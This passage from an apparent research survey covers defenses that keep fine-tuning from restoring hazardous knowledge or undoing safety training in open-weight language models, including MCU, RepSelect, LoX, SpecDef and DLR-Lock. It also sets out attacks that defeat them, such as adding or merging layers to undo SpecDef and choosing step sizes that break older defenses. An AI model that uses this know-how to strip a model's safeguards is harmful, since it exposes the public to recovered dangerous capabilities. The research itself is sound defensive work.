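Xiao and colleagues recorded activations in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on sentences about hazardous computer-security knowledge. The first few components held most of the variance. The researchers then removed the knowledge by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the dangerous text instead of lowering it, and restored it by fine-tuning. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations in the original, edited and relearned models. For each component $v_k$, the recovery ratio

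$$\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

is 1 if relearning reversed the edit completely along that component and 0 if it reversed nothing.

The edit mostly changed the leading components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in those components, but much less of the change in the minor ones. The same pattern held for several other editing methods and for low-rank adapters of rank 8 to 64.

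### Two theorems and their assumptions

Xiao and colleagues explain the pattern with two theorems. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance along $v_k$. In the first theorem, an edit's average squared change along $v_k$ is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, apart from a small noise term. The second is the exponential recovery law from the previous section, in which the recovery speed along $v_k$ is also proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. Together they imply that most of an ordinary edit's change lies in the directions where an attacker can reverse it fastest.

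The proofs assume a linearized regime and an attacker whose data share the developer's leading components, as the previous section mentioned. They also need an assumption about the tangent kernel, which here determines how an update on one text moves the activations for another. Xiao and colleagues assume that this kernel is roughly the same multiple of the identity matrix for every pair of texts. Taken literally, this means that each update shifts the activations for all texts by the same vector, so no edit could affect dangerous text more than harmless text. They describe the assumption as a simplification that exposes the main scaling, and expect the conclusions to hold under moderate departures from it.

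The kernel assumption also removes the reason for slow recovery in the previous section's linear layer. In that layer, the kernel for two inputs is their dot product times the identity, and the variances enter through the dot products. If the kernel is constant instead, an attacker who minimizes the squared distance to the original activations recovers every direction at the same rate. The variance in the exponent must then come from the shape of the attacker's loss. The proof uses the typical size of the attacker's squared gradients in each direction as the speed of recovery, which is correct only under further conditions on the loss. An appendix contains a sounder derivation for one linear layer, where the speed is approximately the variance of the inputs times the variance of the gradients at the output.

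Even if the law holds, recovery is only delayed, since it eventually approaches 100% along every component with nonzero variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore argue separately that minor components might never recover. Suppose that a fraction $\rho$ of the variance along a component comes from features that texts on the same topic share, and the rest is specific to each text. With $B$ texts in a batch, the signal-to-noise ratio of the attacker's gradient is about $\sqrt{B\rho/(1-\rho)}$. For $\rho=0.01$, that is 0.6 with 32 texts and 3.2 with 1,024, so a larger batch can make up for a small $\rho$, though not for $\rho=0$. Xiao and colleagues expect $\rho$ to be near zero for minor components but don't measure it. The argument also limits only what an attacker can learn from related text, so it doesn't apply if the attacker's data contain the removed facts.

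### Relearning after edits to the minor components

Xiao and colleagues implement the idea as Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), a modification to existing editing methods, and apply it to two of them. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) pushes the activations on dangerous text toward a random vector. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, which are thought to store much of its factual knowledge, toward being perpendicular to the original outputs. MCU subtracts the mean direction and the leading components from the activations before computing either loss, so the loss depends mainly on what remains.

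An earlier method by Sondej and Yang, CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), does something similar at a later stage. It computes the loss as usual but filters leading components out of the gradient before each weight update. A developer can use CIR and MCU together.

The main test used 203 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Cyber, a benchmark of hazardous computer-security knowledge. Xiao and colleagues edited the model to remove the facts behind all the questions, fine-tuned it on the facts behind 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. Because the attacker's data don't contain the tested facts, a large recovery suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights. The score is the average probability that the model gives to the right answer. Guessing would score about 25%, and the original model scored 57.6%.

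| Editing method | Score before → after relearning | The same with MCU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 28.8 → 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 31.7 → 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 26.0 → 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

MCU alone hardly helps RMU. Adding CIR to MLP Breaking gives the largest single improvement, lowering the score after relearning by 18.6 points, and adding MCU then lowers it by another 5.6. CIR also preserves the model's other skills. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the original model scored 65.1%, RMU with MCU scored 49.3%, and all versions with CIR scored at least 64%.

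Some of the difference in the last row could come from the different starting scores, so Xiao and colleagues also compared versions that had forgotten the same amount. Relearning raised the score from about 24% to 38.9% without MCU and to 32.6% with it. They also tested whether it matters which directions MCU removes. Removing 32 leading directions gave 31.6% after relearning, while removing 32 from further down the list gave 36.9% and removing 32 random ones gave 37.6%, about the same as no removal. This is good evidence that the leading directions matter, and it doesn't depend on the theorems.

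The evidence that MCU is the best way to use this fact is weaker. Replacing it with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where small changes don't undo the edit, gave a lower score of 28.5% on the same questions, though MCU did better on the other two datasets. The test sets are also small, with about 40 questions for WMDP-Cyber and 29 for WMDP-Bio. On the biology questions, removing two directions gave 36.7% after relearning and removing four gave 24.3%, against 29.7% without MCU. Such a large difference from a small change in the method suggests a lot of noise. But on the cyber questions, MCU also lowered the score after relearning in two other models, from 30.3% to 24.3% in Gemma2-9B and from 41.7% to 36.4% in Qwen3-8B.

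### RepSelect and its overlap proposition

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) finds the directions to avoid from gradients instead of activations. The method sums the gradient of each MLP weight matrix over the dangerous text and computes the singular value decomposition of the sum. It then shrinks the 512 leading components on both the input and output sides, dividing each by the ratio of its singular value to the smallest of the 512. The edit is a single update with the filtered gradient.

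The filter is also meant to protect harmless skills, because harmless text is thought to share the leading directions. The measurements only partly support this. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading components carried 19.3% of the activation variance on dangerous text and 4.5% on harmless text from the same field. Components 301 to 400 carried 5.0% and 3.6%. An edit along a leading direction does disturb harmless text more, because each leading direction carries more of that text's variance than a later one does. But the leading directions also distinguish the two kinds of text best, although Sondej and colleagues conclude the opposite from the same figures.

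In the RepSelect experiments, each method could change the model's predictions on Wikipedia text only up to a fixed limit. On WMDP-Bio, RepSelect reduced the probability of each word or word piece in the correct answer from 16.0% to 2.0%, and relearning raised it only to 3.8%. An older method, NPO, reduced it only to 13.7%, and relearning raised it to 14.8%. NPO's final probability was high mostly because the method removed little of the knowledge within the limit, not because relearning restored it.

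RepSelect did less well at removing a tendency. In Qwen3.5-9B, relearning raised the probability of harmful answers about animal abuse from 9.0% to 18.3%, above the unedited model's 12.8% before any fine-tuning.

Sondej and colleagues support the method with a proposition about overlap. Let $G$ be the gradient on the dangerous text, with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and suppose that the edit has no component along the $k$ leading right singular vectors of $G$. If the attacker's total weight change is a multiple of $G$, then the share of its squared Frobenius norm outside those $k$ directions is

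$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}.$$

Only this share can overlap with the edit, because projecting $G$ away from its leading singular vectors leaves exactly the later terms of its singular value decomposition.

The proposition doesn't imply that the edit is hard to undo, because a small share of a large change may be enough to undo it. With $\epsilon_k=0.05$ and an attack whose norm is five times the edit's, the part of the attack outside the leading directions has norm $5\sqrt{0.05}\approx1.12$ times the edit's.

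An attack can succeed even with no overlap. Suppose a layer has two inputs, the first of which is the leading direction. The removed knowledge arrives as $x=(0.8,0.6)$, and the edit subtracts a unit vector $r$ from the second column of the weight matrix, so the output for $x$ drops by $0.6r$. If the attacker adds $0.75r$ to the first column, the output for $x$ rises by $0.8\cdot0.75\,r=0.6r$, which restores it exactly. This change is smaller than the edit and lies in the direction that the edit avoided. It also shifts the output for the input $(1,0)$ by $0.75r$, so it may damage other skills. Avoiding the leading directions may therefore offer more protection against an attacker who has to preserve those skills, but the proposition doesn't quantify this protection.

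### Does the attacker stay in the avoided directions?

The proposition assumes that the attacker's update is concentrated in the leading directions. To test this, Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the dangerous text for 50 steps and measured the weight change along the leading principal components of one layer's activations. The first 50 components accounted for 34% of the squared change, compared with 33–41% for older editing methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

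These are percentages of the attacker's change within the leading components analyzed, about 400 of the layer's 4,096. They exclude any change in the remaining components. RepSelect shrinks the edit in 512 directions by default, so the excluded components include those where the edit is at full strength.

An attacker may use a different dataset, which may vary most in other directions than the developer's. The Davis–Kahan theorem could in principle limit the difference between the leading subspaces, since they are spanned by eigenvectors of the two datasets' covariance matrices, but here it guarantees almost nothing. In the layer described above, the average variance per direction falls from 0.086% of the total for components 101–300 to 0.050% for components 301–400, so neighboring components in this range differ by only about 0.0002% of the total. For a cutoff there, the bound $2\|E\|/g$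 is below 1 only if the two covariance matrices differ by less than about 0.0001% of the total variance. The ten leading components average 1.9% each, so a 1% relative change in just one of them is more than a hundred times that limit. The theorem therefore can't show that the subspaces are similar, though they may be in practice.

The leading directions can also move during fine-tuning. Before computing its gradient, RepSelect trains a low-rank adapter on the dangerous text to bring out the behavior RepSelect is meant to remove. On WMDP-Bio, after one pass of this training, the 50 leading gradient directions overlapped with the original ones by only 49%. The directions from two adapters trained with different random seeds overlapped by 90%, so chance explains little of the shift. Relearning is also fine-tuning on similar text, so it probably moves these directions too, but the proposition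 treats them as fixed.

Other datasets have so far helped the attacker less. Fine-tuning the edited model on ordinary biology text raised the answer probability from 2.0% to 2.1%, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left it at 2.0%. Neither dataset targets the directions that the edit used. The recovery law predicts fast relearning in those directions if an attacker's data varies strongly in them.

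Sondej and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the defense and updates the model only outside the 512 leading directions of the attacker's own gradient. If the edit survives ordinary relearning because relearning rarely changes the model outside those leading directions, this attack should do better. It did worse, reaching 2.7% compared with 3.8% for ordinary relearning. Step sizes up to ten times as large didn't help, and the largest destroyed the model. The attack may therefore be limited by what can be learned about the tested facts from the attacker's data, rather than by which directions the updates change. The result is also consistent with the two-input example, in which the attacker compensates for the edit by changing the model along the leading directions.

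Xiao and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the edited model to reproduce the original model's activations. Under their own kernel assumption, such training should recover all directions equally fast. Against MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, it reached 28.7% on the cyber questions, below the 31.6% of ordinary relearning, and 28.0% on the biology questions, slightly above the 26.4% of ordinary relearning. (The threat model is odd, because an attacker who has the original model doesn't need to recover anything.)

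*RepSelect* states in a corollary that an adapter of rank at most $k$ has no overlap with the edit. But low rank alone doesn't confine an adapter to the $k$ leading directions. The argument relies on training to favor the directions with the highest variance, and the measurements show little sign of such a preference. In four layers of Llama-3.2-3B, 13–16% of a low-rank adapter's measured change was in the first 50 components, compared with 12.5% for an even spread over 400 components and 17–27% for full fine-tuning. The adapter was therefore less concentrated in the leading directions than full fine-tuning in this test. Xiao and colleagues varied the adapter rank for the older editing methods but not for models edited with MCU.

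Neither group varied the attacker's optimizer. This omission matters because preconditioning removes the difference between fast and slow directions in a linear layer, and Adam may remove part of it. The experiments show that these edits withstand particular fine-tuning runs much better than older edits do, but the results don't provide an update certificate for attackers who can choose the optimizer.

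### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

Keeping an edit away from shared directions makes sense only if the unwanted behavior has directions of its own. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in a related case, training a model to refuse harmful requests. For each weight matrix in five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's and took the leading singular vectors of the difference as the candidate safety subspace.

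They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the candidate safety subspace. They repeated this with two control subspaces, one spanned by randomly chosen singular vectors of the same difference and the other by singular vectors of a random matrix. The share of the weight change they kept grew linearly with the number of directions, at the same rate for all three subspaces and both kinds of training. Harmful fine-tuning was therefore no more concentrated in the safety subspace than mathematics training.

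The leading directions did have more effect on behavior. In Llama-2 7B, harmful fine-tuning raised an automated harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.74 to 3.41. The score rose to 2.61 with only the leading half of the directions, and to 2.09 and 2.15 with the two controls, which also used half. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 20% to 30% with the full change, to 26% with the leading half, and to 25% with either control. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify learning of every kind.

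The leading directions may still matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, although they aren't exclusive to safety. In this model, the leading half preserved 52% of the full increase in harmfulness, compared with 21% and 25% for the controls. For mathematics, it preserved about 60%, compared with 50%.

Three further experiments also failed to isolate safety:

- When a fifth of the training data was harmful, removing the candidate subspace from the weight change lowered mathematics accuracy along with harmfulness.
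- The leading directions of harmful fine-tuning overlapped more with those of mathematics training than with those of the original safety training.
- Activations on two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations on mathematics prompts.

This is strong evidence against simple filters that remove a "safety subspace" or a "harmful subspace" from a weight change. It is less direct evidence against MCU and RepSelect, which remove knowledge rather than train the model to refuse, and which work mainly in the minor directions. Those directions could still be more specific to a behavior.

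### Strengthening a low-rank part of safety training

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, report that a low-rank safety subspace is useful for defense. Their method, low-rank extrapolation, takes the same difference between safety-trained and base weights, $\Delta W$, and adds more of its leading part:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,U_kU_k^\top\Delta W.$$

The columns of $U_k$ are the $k$ leading left singular vectors of $\Delta W$. In the main experiment, on Llama-2-7B, $k=6$ and $\alpha=1.25$, so the method multiplies the six largest singular values of $\Delta W$ by 2.25. The researchers chose $k=6$ because a rank-six version of $\Delta W$ was enough to make the base model about as safe as the safety-trained one.

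They then fine-tuned the models and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded. After training on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions, the rate was 52% without LoX and 7% with it. After training on openly harmful examples, the rate was 63% without LoX and 9% with it. The model with LoX could still learn a new task. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it reached 36.5% accuracy, compared with 37.1% without LoX.

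LoX did not always help. On a model with about a third as much safety training data, it raised the success rate of one attack, which trains the model to adopt a new identity, from 69.3% to 81.3%. It also gave no benefit when Perin and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics at the highest step size they tried.

These results are compatible with most of what Ponkshe and colleagues found. LoX needs directions that strongly affect safety, but they can affect other behavior too, because LoX strengthens them instead of filtering them out. The two studies also tested different numbers of directions. The smallest group Ponkshe and colleagues tested contained 1% of the directions, about 40 in a matrix with 4,096 rows, so their experiments don't rule out a special role for the first six.

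The studies conflict over what fine-tuning does to those directions. Perin and colleagues added the fine-tuning change to $\Delta W$ and found that the leading directions then held a smaller share of the total. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning erodes the safety subspace. But any change spread evenly over all directions would lower that share, and Ponkshe and colleagues found such a spread for both harmful and useful training. The smaller share therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning targets the safety subspace. Perin and colleagues also found that models that kept a larger share stayed safer, but this correlation doesn't establish causation.

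LoX works by making the safety-related change larger, whereas MCU and RepSelect are designed to put the edit where relearning is slow, so LoX relies on a different mechanism even though it seems to contradict the advice to avoid leading directions. The recovery law would predict only a small benefit from a larger change. Along a direction with speed $c\sigma^2$, making the initial displacement 2.25 times as large adds $\ln(2.25)/(c\sigma^2)$ updates, or about eight if $c\sigma^2=0.1$. Moving the change to a low-variance direction would add far more.

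The measured benefit of LoX lasted longer than that. After several passes through the Dolly data at a larger step size, the most helpful model with LoX complied with 33% of harmful prompts, compared with 60% for the most helpful model without it. The law may not apply, since harmless fine-tuning doesn't train the model to return to its base weights. Perin and colleagues suggest instead that LoX moves the model away from a boundary between safe and unsafe weights, into a flatter region where the same fine-tuning does less harm.

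## Can a model's weights be rescaled to slow an attacker down?

LoX enlarges part of a model's safety training, which changes how the model behaves. A developer can also enlarge weights without changing any output, by scaling up one matrix and adding a layer after it that scales the result back down. This can still greatly change how fine-tuning goes. In their February 2026 study of convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues use this in a defense called SpecDef (spectral deformation). They base it on a theorem about singular values and principal angles, and also prove that an informed attacker can get around it.

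### Why high curvature forces small steps

Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. In the linear layer discussed earlier, the curvature along a direction is the variance of the inputs along it. Plain gradient descent on that layer is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, and the same limit applies near a minimum of any smooth loss. If the largest curvature is 1,000,000, the step size must be below 0.000002, so each step removes less than 0.0002% of the error along a direction with curvature 1.

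Rosati and colleagues rely on a second mechanism, arguing that updates become numerically ineffective below a certain step size and that many language models fail to learn below 0.000001. They therefore suggest starting with a multiplier of about a million, though smaller ones often worked. But their relearning runs ended after at most 510 updates, so a failure at a tiny step size may only mean that the run was too short.

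### The curvature bound

The Hessian of a large model has far too many entries to compute. Nguyen and colleagues object to earlier curvature-based defenses because even estimating the Hessian takes a lot of compute. Rosati and colleagues avoid this problem with a theorem that uses a single weight matrix to give a lower bound on the largest curvature.

In a network with one weight per layer and output $f=c\,b\,a\,x$, the second derivative with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $bx$. The curvature with respect to these two weights therefore depends on $b$, the weight between them.

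In a network of matrices, the corresponding block of the Hessian can be a product $PWQ$. Here $W$ is the weight matrix in the middle, and $P$ and $Q$ depend on the inputs and on the derivatives of the activation functions. A block's largest singular value can't exceed that of the whole matrix, so

$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ \sigma_1(PWQ)\ \ge\ \sigma_p(P)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma_q(Q)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

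for any choice of $p$ and $q$. The angle $\theta_1$ lies between the leading output direction of $WQ$ and the $p$ input directions that $P$ stretches most. The angle $\theta_2$ lies between the leading input direction of $W$ and the $q$ leading output directions of $Q$.

The bound includes the cosines because a large singular value has no effect on the product if the neighboring factors don't act on its singular directions. $W$ may stretch one direction a millionfold, but if $P$ sends the resulting output to zero, the product doesn't grow. If a cosine is zero, the bound is zero, whatever the size of $\sigma_1(W)$. Raising $p$ counts more of $P$'s directions and so increases the cosine, but it also lowers $\sigma_p(P)$, which is zero once $p$ exceeds the rank of $P$. Rosati and colleagues give rank deficiency as a reason why rescaling the query and key matrices in attention layers works poorly.

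In small random three-layer networks where $W$ had a largest singular value of 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true largest curvature averaged 580. Both figures measure the curvature of the network's output. The loss has similar curvature only while the model still fits the attacker's data badly, as the proof assumes.

### How SpecDef works, and where its proof goes wrong

SpecDef starts from the singular value decomposition $W=U\Sigma V^\top$ and multiplies the $k$ largest singular values by $\alpha$. With $T$ the diagonal matrix that has $\alpha$ in the first $k$ places and 1 elsewhere, the two new layers are

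$$\tilde W=U\,T\Sigma\,V^\top,\qquad S=U\,T^{-1}U^\top,\qquad S\tilde W=W.$$

For $W=\mathrm{diag}(10,5)$, $k=1$ and $\alpha=1{,}000$, the inflated layer is $\mathrm{diag}(10{,}000,\,5)$ and the compensating layer $S$ is $\mathrm{diag}(0.001,\,1)$. The outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Llama's scores on several standard benchmarks changed by at most about one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. Rescaling ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took under 15 seconds.

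The proof that SpecDef raises curvature uses the wrong block of the Hessian, the one for the weights before and after the new pair of layers. That block contains the product $S\tilde W$, which equals $W$, so it doesn't grow. In the example, $\tilde W$ inflates the direction $(1,0)$, while the leading direction of $S$ is $(0,1)$, so the cosine between them is zero. Including the other direction of $S$ introduces a factor of 0.001, which cancels the multiplier.

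The conclusion is still right, because another block does grow. The weights of $S$ receive inputs that $\tilde W$ has made up to $\alpha$ times larger, so a small change to $S$ has a large effect on the output. Rosati and colleagues measured this block in their numerical test. But the extra curvature affects only attacks that train the new pair of layers. In their October 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues note that rescaling only frozen weights leaves the gradient on the trained weights unchanged.

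### A wider gap and a shorter distance

SpecDef also produces a large spectral gap, which strengthens the guarantees from the subspace theorems. In the example, the gap grows from 5 to 9,995. The reversed Wedin bound then implies that a change must have norm at least 4,997.5 to turn the leading singular vector by 90°, compared with 2.5 before.

This doesn't make the layer's behavior harder to change. Halving the original layer's output for the input $(1,0)$ takes a change of size 5 to $W$. In the rescaled pair, changing one entry of $S$ from 0.001 to 0.0005 has the same effect. The rescaling made the subspace bound 2,000 times larger, but it also made the weight change needed to halve the output 10,000 times smaller.

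The shorter distance also weakens the argument that higher curvature slows training. The formulas that Rosati and colleagues cite give a sufficient number of updates, and an attack may need fewer. For Nesterov's accelerated method, the formula depends on the curvature times the squared distance to the solution. Suppose an attacker with a squared loss trains only the entry of $S$ that compensates for one inflated direction. Compared with training the original singular value, the curvature is $\alpha^2$ times as large and the distance is $1/\alpha$ times as large (for a singular value of 1). The product is unchanged, so the formula gives the same number of updates for every $\alpha$.

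Rosati and colleagues found that small networks needed more updates when their weight matrices had larger singular values. But they set each network's step size to 0.1 divided by its measured curvature, so part of the slowdown comes from that rule.

### Ten earlier defenses

To compare SpecDef with older methods, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned ten defended models on 1,020 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio and tested them on 255 others. A run ended when the model passed 60% accuracy, after 510 updates, or when its perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a doubling means that training has damaged the model. The undefended Llama model scored about 48% before any fine-tuning, so an attacker doesn't need to reach 60% to restore what an edit removed.

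| Model | Updates to reach about 60%, step size 0.000001 | Step size 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 | 20 |
| RR | 300 | 23 |
| RMU | not reached (56%) | 23 |
| SimNPO | not reached (50%) | 30 |
| RepNoise | not reached (47%) | 33 |
| NPO | not reached (51%) | 46 |
| GradDiff | not reached (44%) | 50 |
| NPO-SAM | not reached (46%) | 63 |
| TAR | not reached (31%) | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance | not tested | 126 |
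| Undefended Llama | 93 | 10 |

Seven of the nine defenses tested at the smaller step size seemed to hold, but all ten tested at the larger one failed within 20 to 126 updates, averaged over three runs. Anyone who tested only the smaller step size would have drawn the wrong conclusion about most of these methods.

The attack took longest on Deep Ignorance, a separate model whose developers filtered dangerous text out of its training data. At a step size of 0.00001, the model was still at 48% after 510 updates. When Rosati and colleagues averaged each gradient over more examples, it passed 60% in about 200 updates. They take this as a sign that the filtered model's gradients on the dangerous material may be noisy.

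### SpecDef in the same test

Rosati and colleagues then applied SpecDef to the ELM model, rescaling the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen weight matrices. With a multiplier of 10,000, perplexity doubled in every run at all five step sizes, usually at the first check, after ten updates. Accuracy at that point was below the 25% expected from guessing.

They count these runs as successful defenses because the attacker ends up with a broken model. That is reasonable under Zloczower and colleagues' standard, which requires an attack to preserve general capability. But the experiment shows that every step size tested was too large, not that relearning was slow. None of the step sizes was below 0.000001.

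Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon, the three optimizers tested that estimate curvature, didn't get around the defense. Exact preconditioning would remove the difference between steep and flat directions in a linear layer, but these optimizers only approximate it. Muon did best, though it too broke the model in every run with a multiplier of 100,000.

Rosati and colleagues did test smaller steps on an image model. They rescaled 48 matrices by 10,000 in a version of Stable Diffusion from which other researchers had erased Van Gogh's style. They then trained low-rank adapters on 20 images in that style and measured how much less the results resembled the style than those from an unprotected model. On one similarity measure, the gap was 44% at a step size of 0.0001. At 0.000001 and 0.0000001 it was slightly negative, so the protection had disappeared. With a multiplier of a million, the gap at those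 two smaller step sizes was 50% and 39%, respectively.

The older defense IMMA kept a gap above 50% at the two smallest step sizes, probably because steps that small hardly change an ordinary model. SpecDef seems to have made these small steps effective at changing the model.

### Moderate multipliers can help the attacker

The same thing happened in language models. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on harmful questions and answers until a classifier flagged more than 60% of its answers as harmful. At the smallest step size, this took 293 updates without SpecDef and 33 with a multiplier of 1,000. This comparison is imperfect because perplexity doubled in at least one of the three rescaled runs, and the classifier sometimes flags garbled text as harmful.

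The result for RepNoise is clearer, and shows that SpecDef removed most of the protection RepNoise provided. Without rescaling, only 10% of the model's answers were harmful after 2,597 updates. With a multiplier of 1,000, the share reached 71% after 40 updates, and no run met the criterion for a damaged model.

Adam's update rule suggests why. It moves each weight by about the step size, regardless of the gradient's magnitude. The compensating layer's weights receive inflated inputs, so the same movement changes the output much more. For those weights, a moderate multiplier works like a larger step size, and a very large one works like a step size big enough to wreck the model.

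Rosati and colleagues also used the rescaling deliberately against seven earlier defenses. Without rescaling, none of the seven models reached 60% on WMDP-Bio within 510 updates. With a multiplier of only 10 in 20 layers, six of them reached 60% in 23 to 196 updates on average. The seventh, TAR, averaged 51%, and at least one of its runs damaged the model.

This led Rosati and colleagues to hypothesize that the older defenses slow training by aligning the training signal with singular vectors whose singular values are small, which makes the loss locally flat for harmful data. The weight matrices of those models have ordinary singular values, none above about 15, so the defenses don't slow training by inflating curvature. Rosati and colleagues propose that future defenses control the alignment directly. Subspace theorems would be more relevant to such a defense than to SpecDef, because that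 defense would depend on the directions of singular vectors. But the evidence for the hypothesis is indirect, since it comes mostly from which attacks succeeded.

### What it costs to undo the rescaling

Two theorems limit what this kind of defense can achieve. The first assumes bounded inputs and activation functions whose derivatives are also bounded. Under these conditions, a developer can make the curvature arbitrarily large only by changing the weight matrices. The second gives a price for reversing that. If a network has $n$ weight matrices and the largest singular value among them is $M$, an attacker who adds at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers can bring the largest singular value down to

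$$M^{1/k}.$$

A product of $k$ moderately large factors can replace one enormous factor $M$. For $M=1{,}000{,}000$ and $k=3$, the largest singular value falls to 100. If the developer increases $M$ tenfold, the attacker needs only one more layer per original layer to keep the largest singular value at 10.

In Llama with a single rescaled layer, adding one layer was enough to restore relearning at a multiplier of 100,000, two at a million, and three at a billion. With these layers added, the attack took 30 to 130 updates to pass 60%, compared with 80 for the unrescaled model.

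Rescaling every layer increased the parameters, memory and time needed for reversal. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M. Fine-tuning could normally remove this model's safety training within ten updates. SpecDef alone increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. Reversing it took about 4 times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million. They give these multiples relative to the rescaled model, but the largest total they report, 4.99 billion parameters, is only 5.7 times 876 million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the average time per update rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so ten updates take 75 seconds.

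These figures are upper bounds on the minimum effort an attacker needs, not lower bounds, because the second theorem describes one way to reverse the defense and proves that it works. Rosati and colleagues concede that an attacker can undo SpecDef with much less effort by merging the added layers. Since $S\tilde W=W$, merging restores the original matrix whatever the multiplier and returns the model to its original size. They didn't try to hide the rescaling, because their theorem already gives the attacker a general way around such defenses.

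They describe their results as "*provably* ruling out" convergence-rate control as a route to security guarantees, but the theorems apply to defenses that slow training by raising curvature. The theorems don't cover defenses that flatten the loss, against which the evidence is experimental, or defenses that make each update take more computation without increasing the number of updates.

### Preventing accidents and stopping attackers

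Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef for what they call the safety regime, where nobody is trying to defeat the defense. Ordinary users can accidentally damage a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for something harmless, and a model that breaks immediately makes this less likely. In the security regime, where the attacker is motivated and may have considerable skill and money, Rosati and colleagues expect even a large increase in the amount of training required to deter only people with few resources. They suggest hardware attestation and encryption as more promising sources of guarantees.

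Even in the first use, SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. A user with a legitimate purpose has to remove the protection first, which leaves them as exposed to accidents as they would be without it. The RepNoise result suggests that a multiplier that is too small could also speed up accidental damage.

A defense that raised curvature only for harmful data would be more useful. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, published by Rosati and coauthors in July 2026, addresses this problem. In October, Rosati and colleagues described it and the February paper as studying changes to curvature that preserve a model's function, with convergence guarantees "under specified attack assumptions". Such guarantees don't automatically cover an attacker who first rewrites the weights. In the linear setting of Zheng and colleagues, a developer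 can raise the condition number for harmful data above that for harmless data only to the extent that the two datasets vary differently.

### Locking weights by making each update expensive

In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) instead try to increase the compute each update requires. They call a model locked by a factor $\kappa$ if the minimum GPU-hours needed to adapt it are at least $\kappa$ times the minimum needed to adapt the original. Both totals include any search for a good step size. A proof of this property would be a compute certificate, stated relative to the compute needed to adapt the unlocked model.

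Rescaling a model's weights does little to slow an attacker who can inspect them, because the attacker can detect and reverse the rescaling with negligible computation. When a defender inserts an invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear layers, the product of the layers stays the same, so the attacker can compute a standard factorization of that product that doesn't depend on which matrix the defender chose.

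Training doesn't seem to produce a harder-to-detect defense either. Sakamoto and colleagues trained a small image classifier to keep its outputs while moving its weights far away or increasing its curvature. They tried 29 penalty strengths and three step sizes. No run came close to the solutions that simple rescaling provides, even though those solutions preserve the outputs exactly. They argue that the defender has to use optimization to find weights that resist it.

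DLR-Lock relies on the fact that training a model takes more memory than running it. A model that only produces answers can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but standard training has to store them until it has computed the gradient. DLR-Lock therefore replaces each MLP block with a very deep stack of thin blocks that has about the same number of weights. The developer first trains each stack to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaces, then trains all the stacks together to match the original model's predictions.

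With activations of length $d$ and thin blocks of rank $r$, each thin block has about $2dr$ weights. If $d=4{,}096$, $r=64$, and the original MLP block has three weight matrices and an internal width of 14,336, a stack of 336 thin blocks has as many weights as the original block. Training has to store at least one list of 4,096 numbers for each thin block, or about 1.4 million numbers per word or word piece. For the original block, it stores roughly three lists of 14,336, or 43,000 numbers. The stack therefore requires storing about 32 times as many numbers, and this ratio grows in proportion to $d/r$.

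Sakamoto and colleagues also prove that the training cost grows at least in proportion to $d/r$, but only for plain fine-tuning that keeps all activations in memory. The proof assumes that the locked and original models need the same amount of data, that activations take up most of the memory, and that training speed is proportional to the number of examples that fit in memory. It doesn't cover an attacker who discards activations and recomputes them when needed, which saves memory but takes more computation.

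DLR-Lock has two advantages over SpecDef. The thin blocks contain nonlinear steps, so an attacker can't merge them into the original MLP by multiplying matrices. Freezing the blocks doesn't avoid the extra memory use either, because training the layers below still requires the stored inputs to those nonlinear steps. Sakamoto and colleagues tested frozen parameters, low-rank adapters and attempts to train ordinary MLPs to imitate the locked stacks, using Qwen3 and models they trained themselves. They report that none of these made adaptation efficient again.

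The lock increases the compute needed for all fine-tuning, including by legitimate users. If one attacker does the work to recover an ordinary model and shares it, others can fine-tune that copy without the extra compute.

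## Why can two models with identical behavior resist fine-tuning differently?

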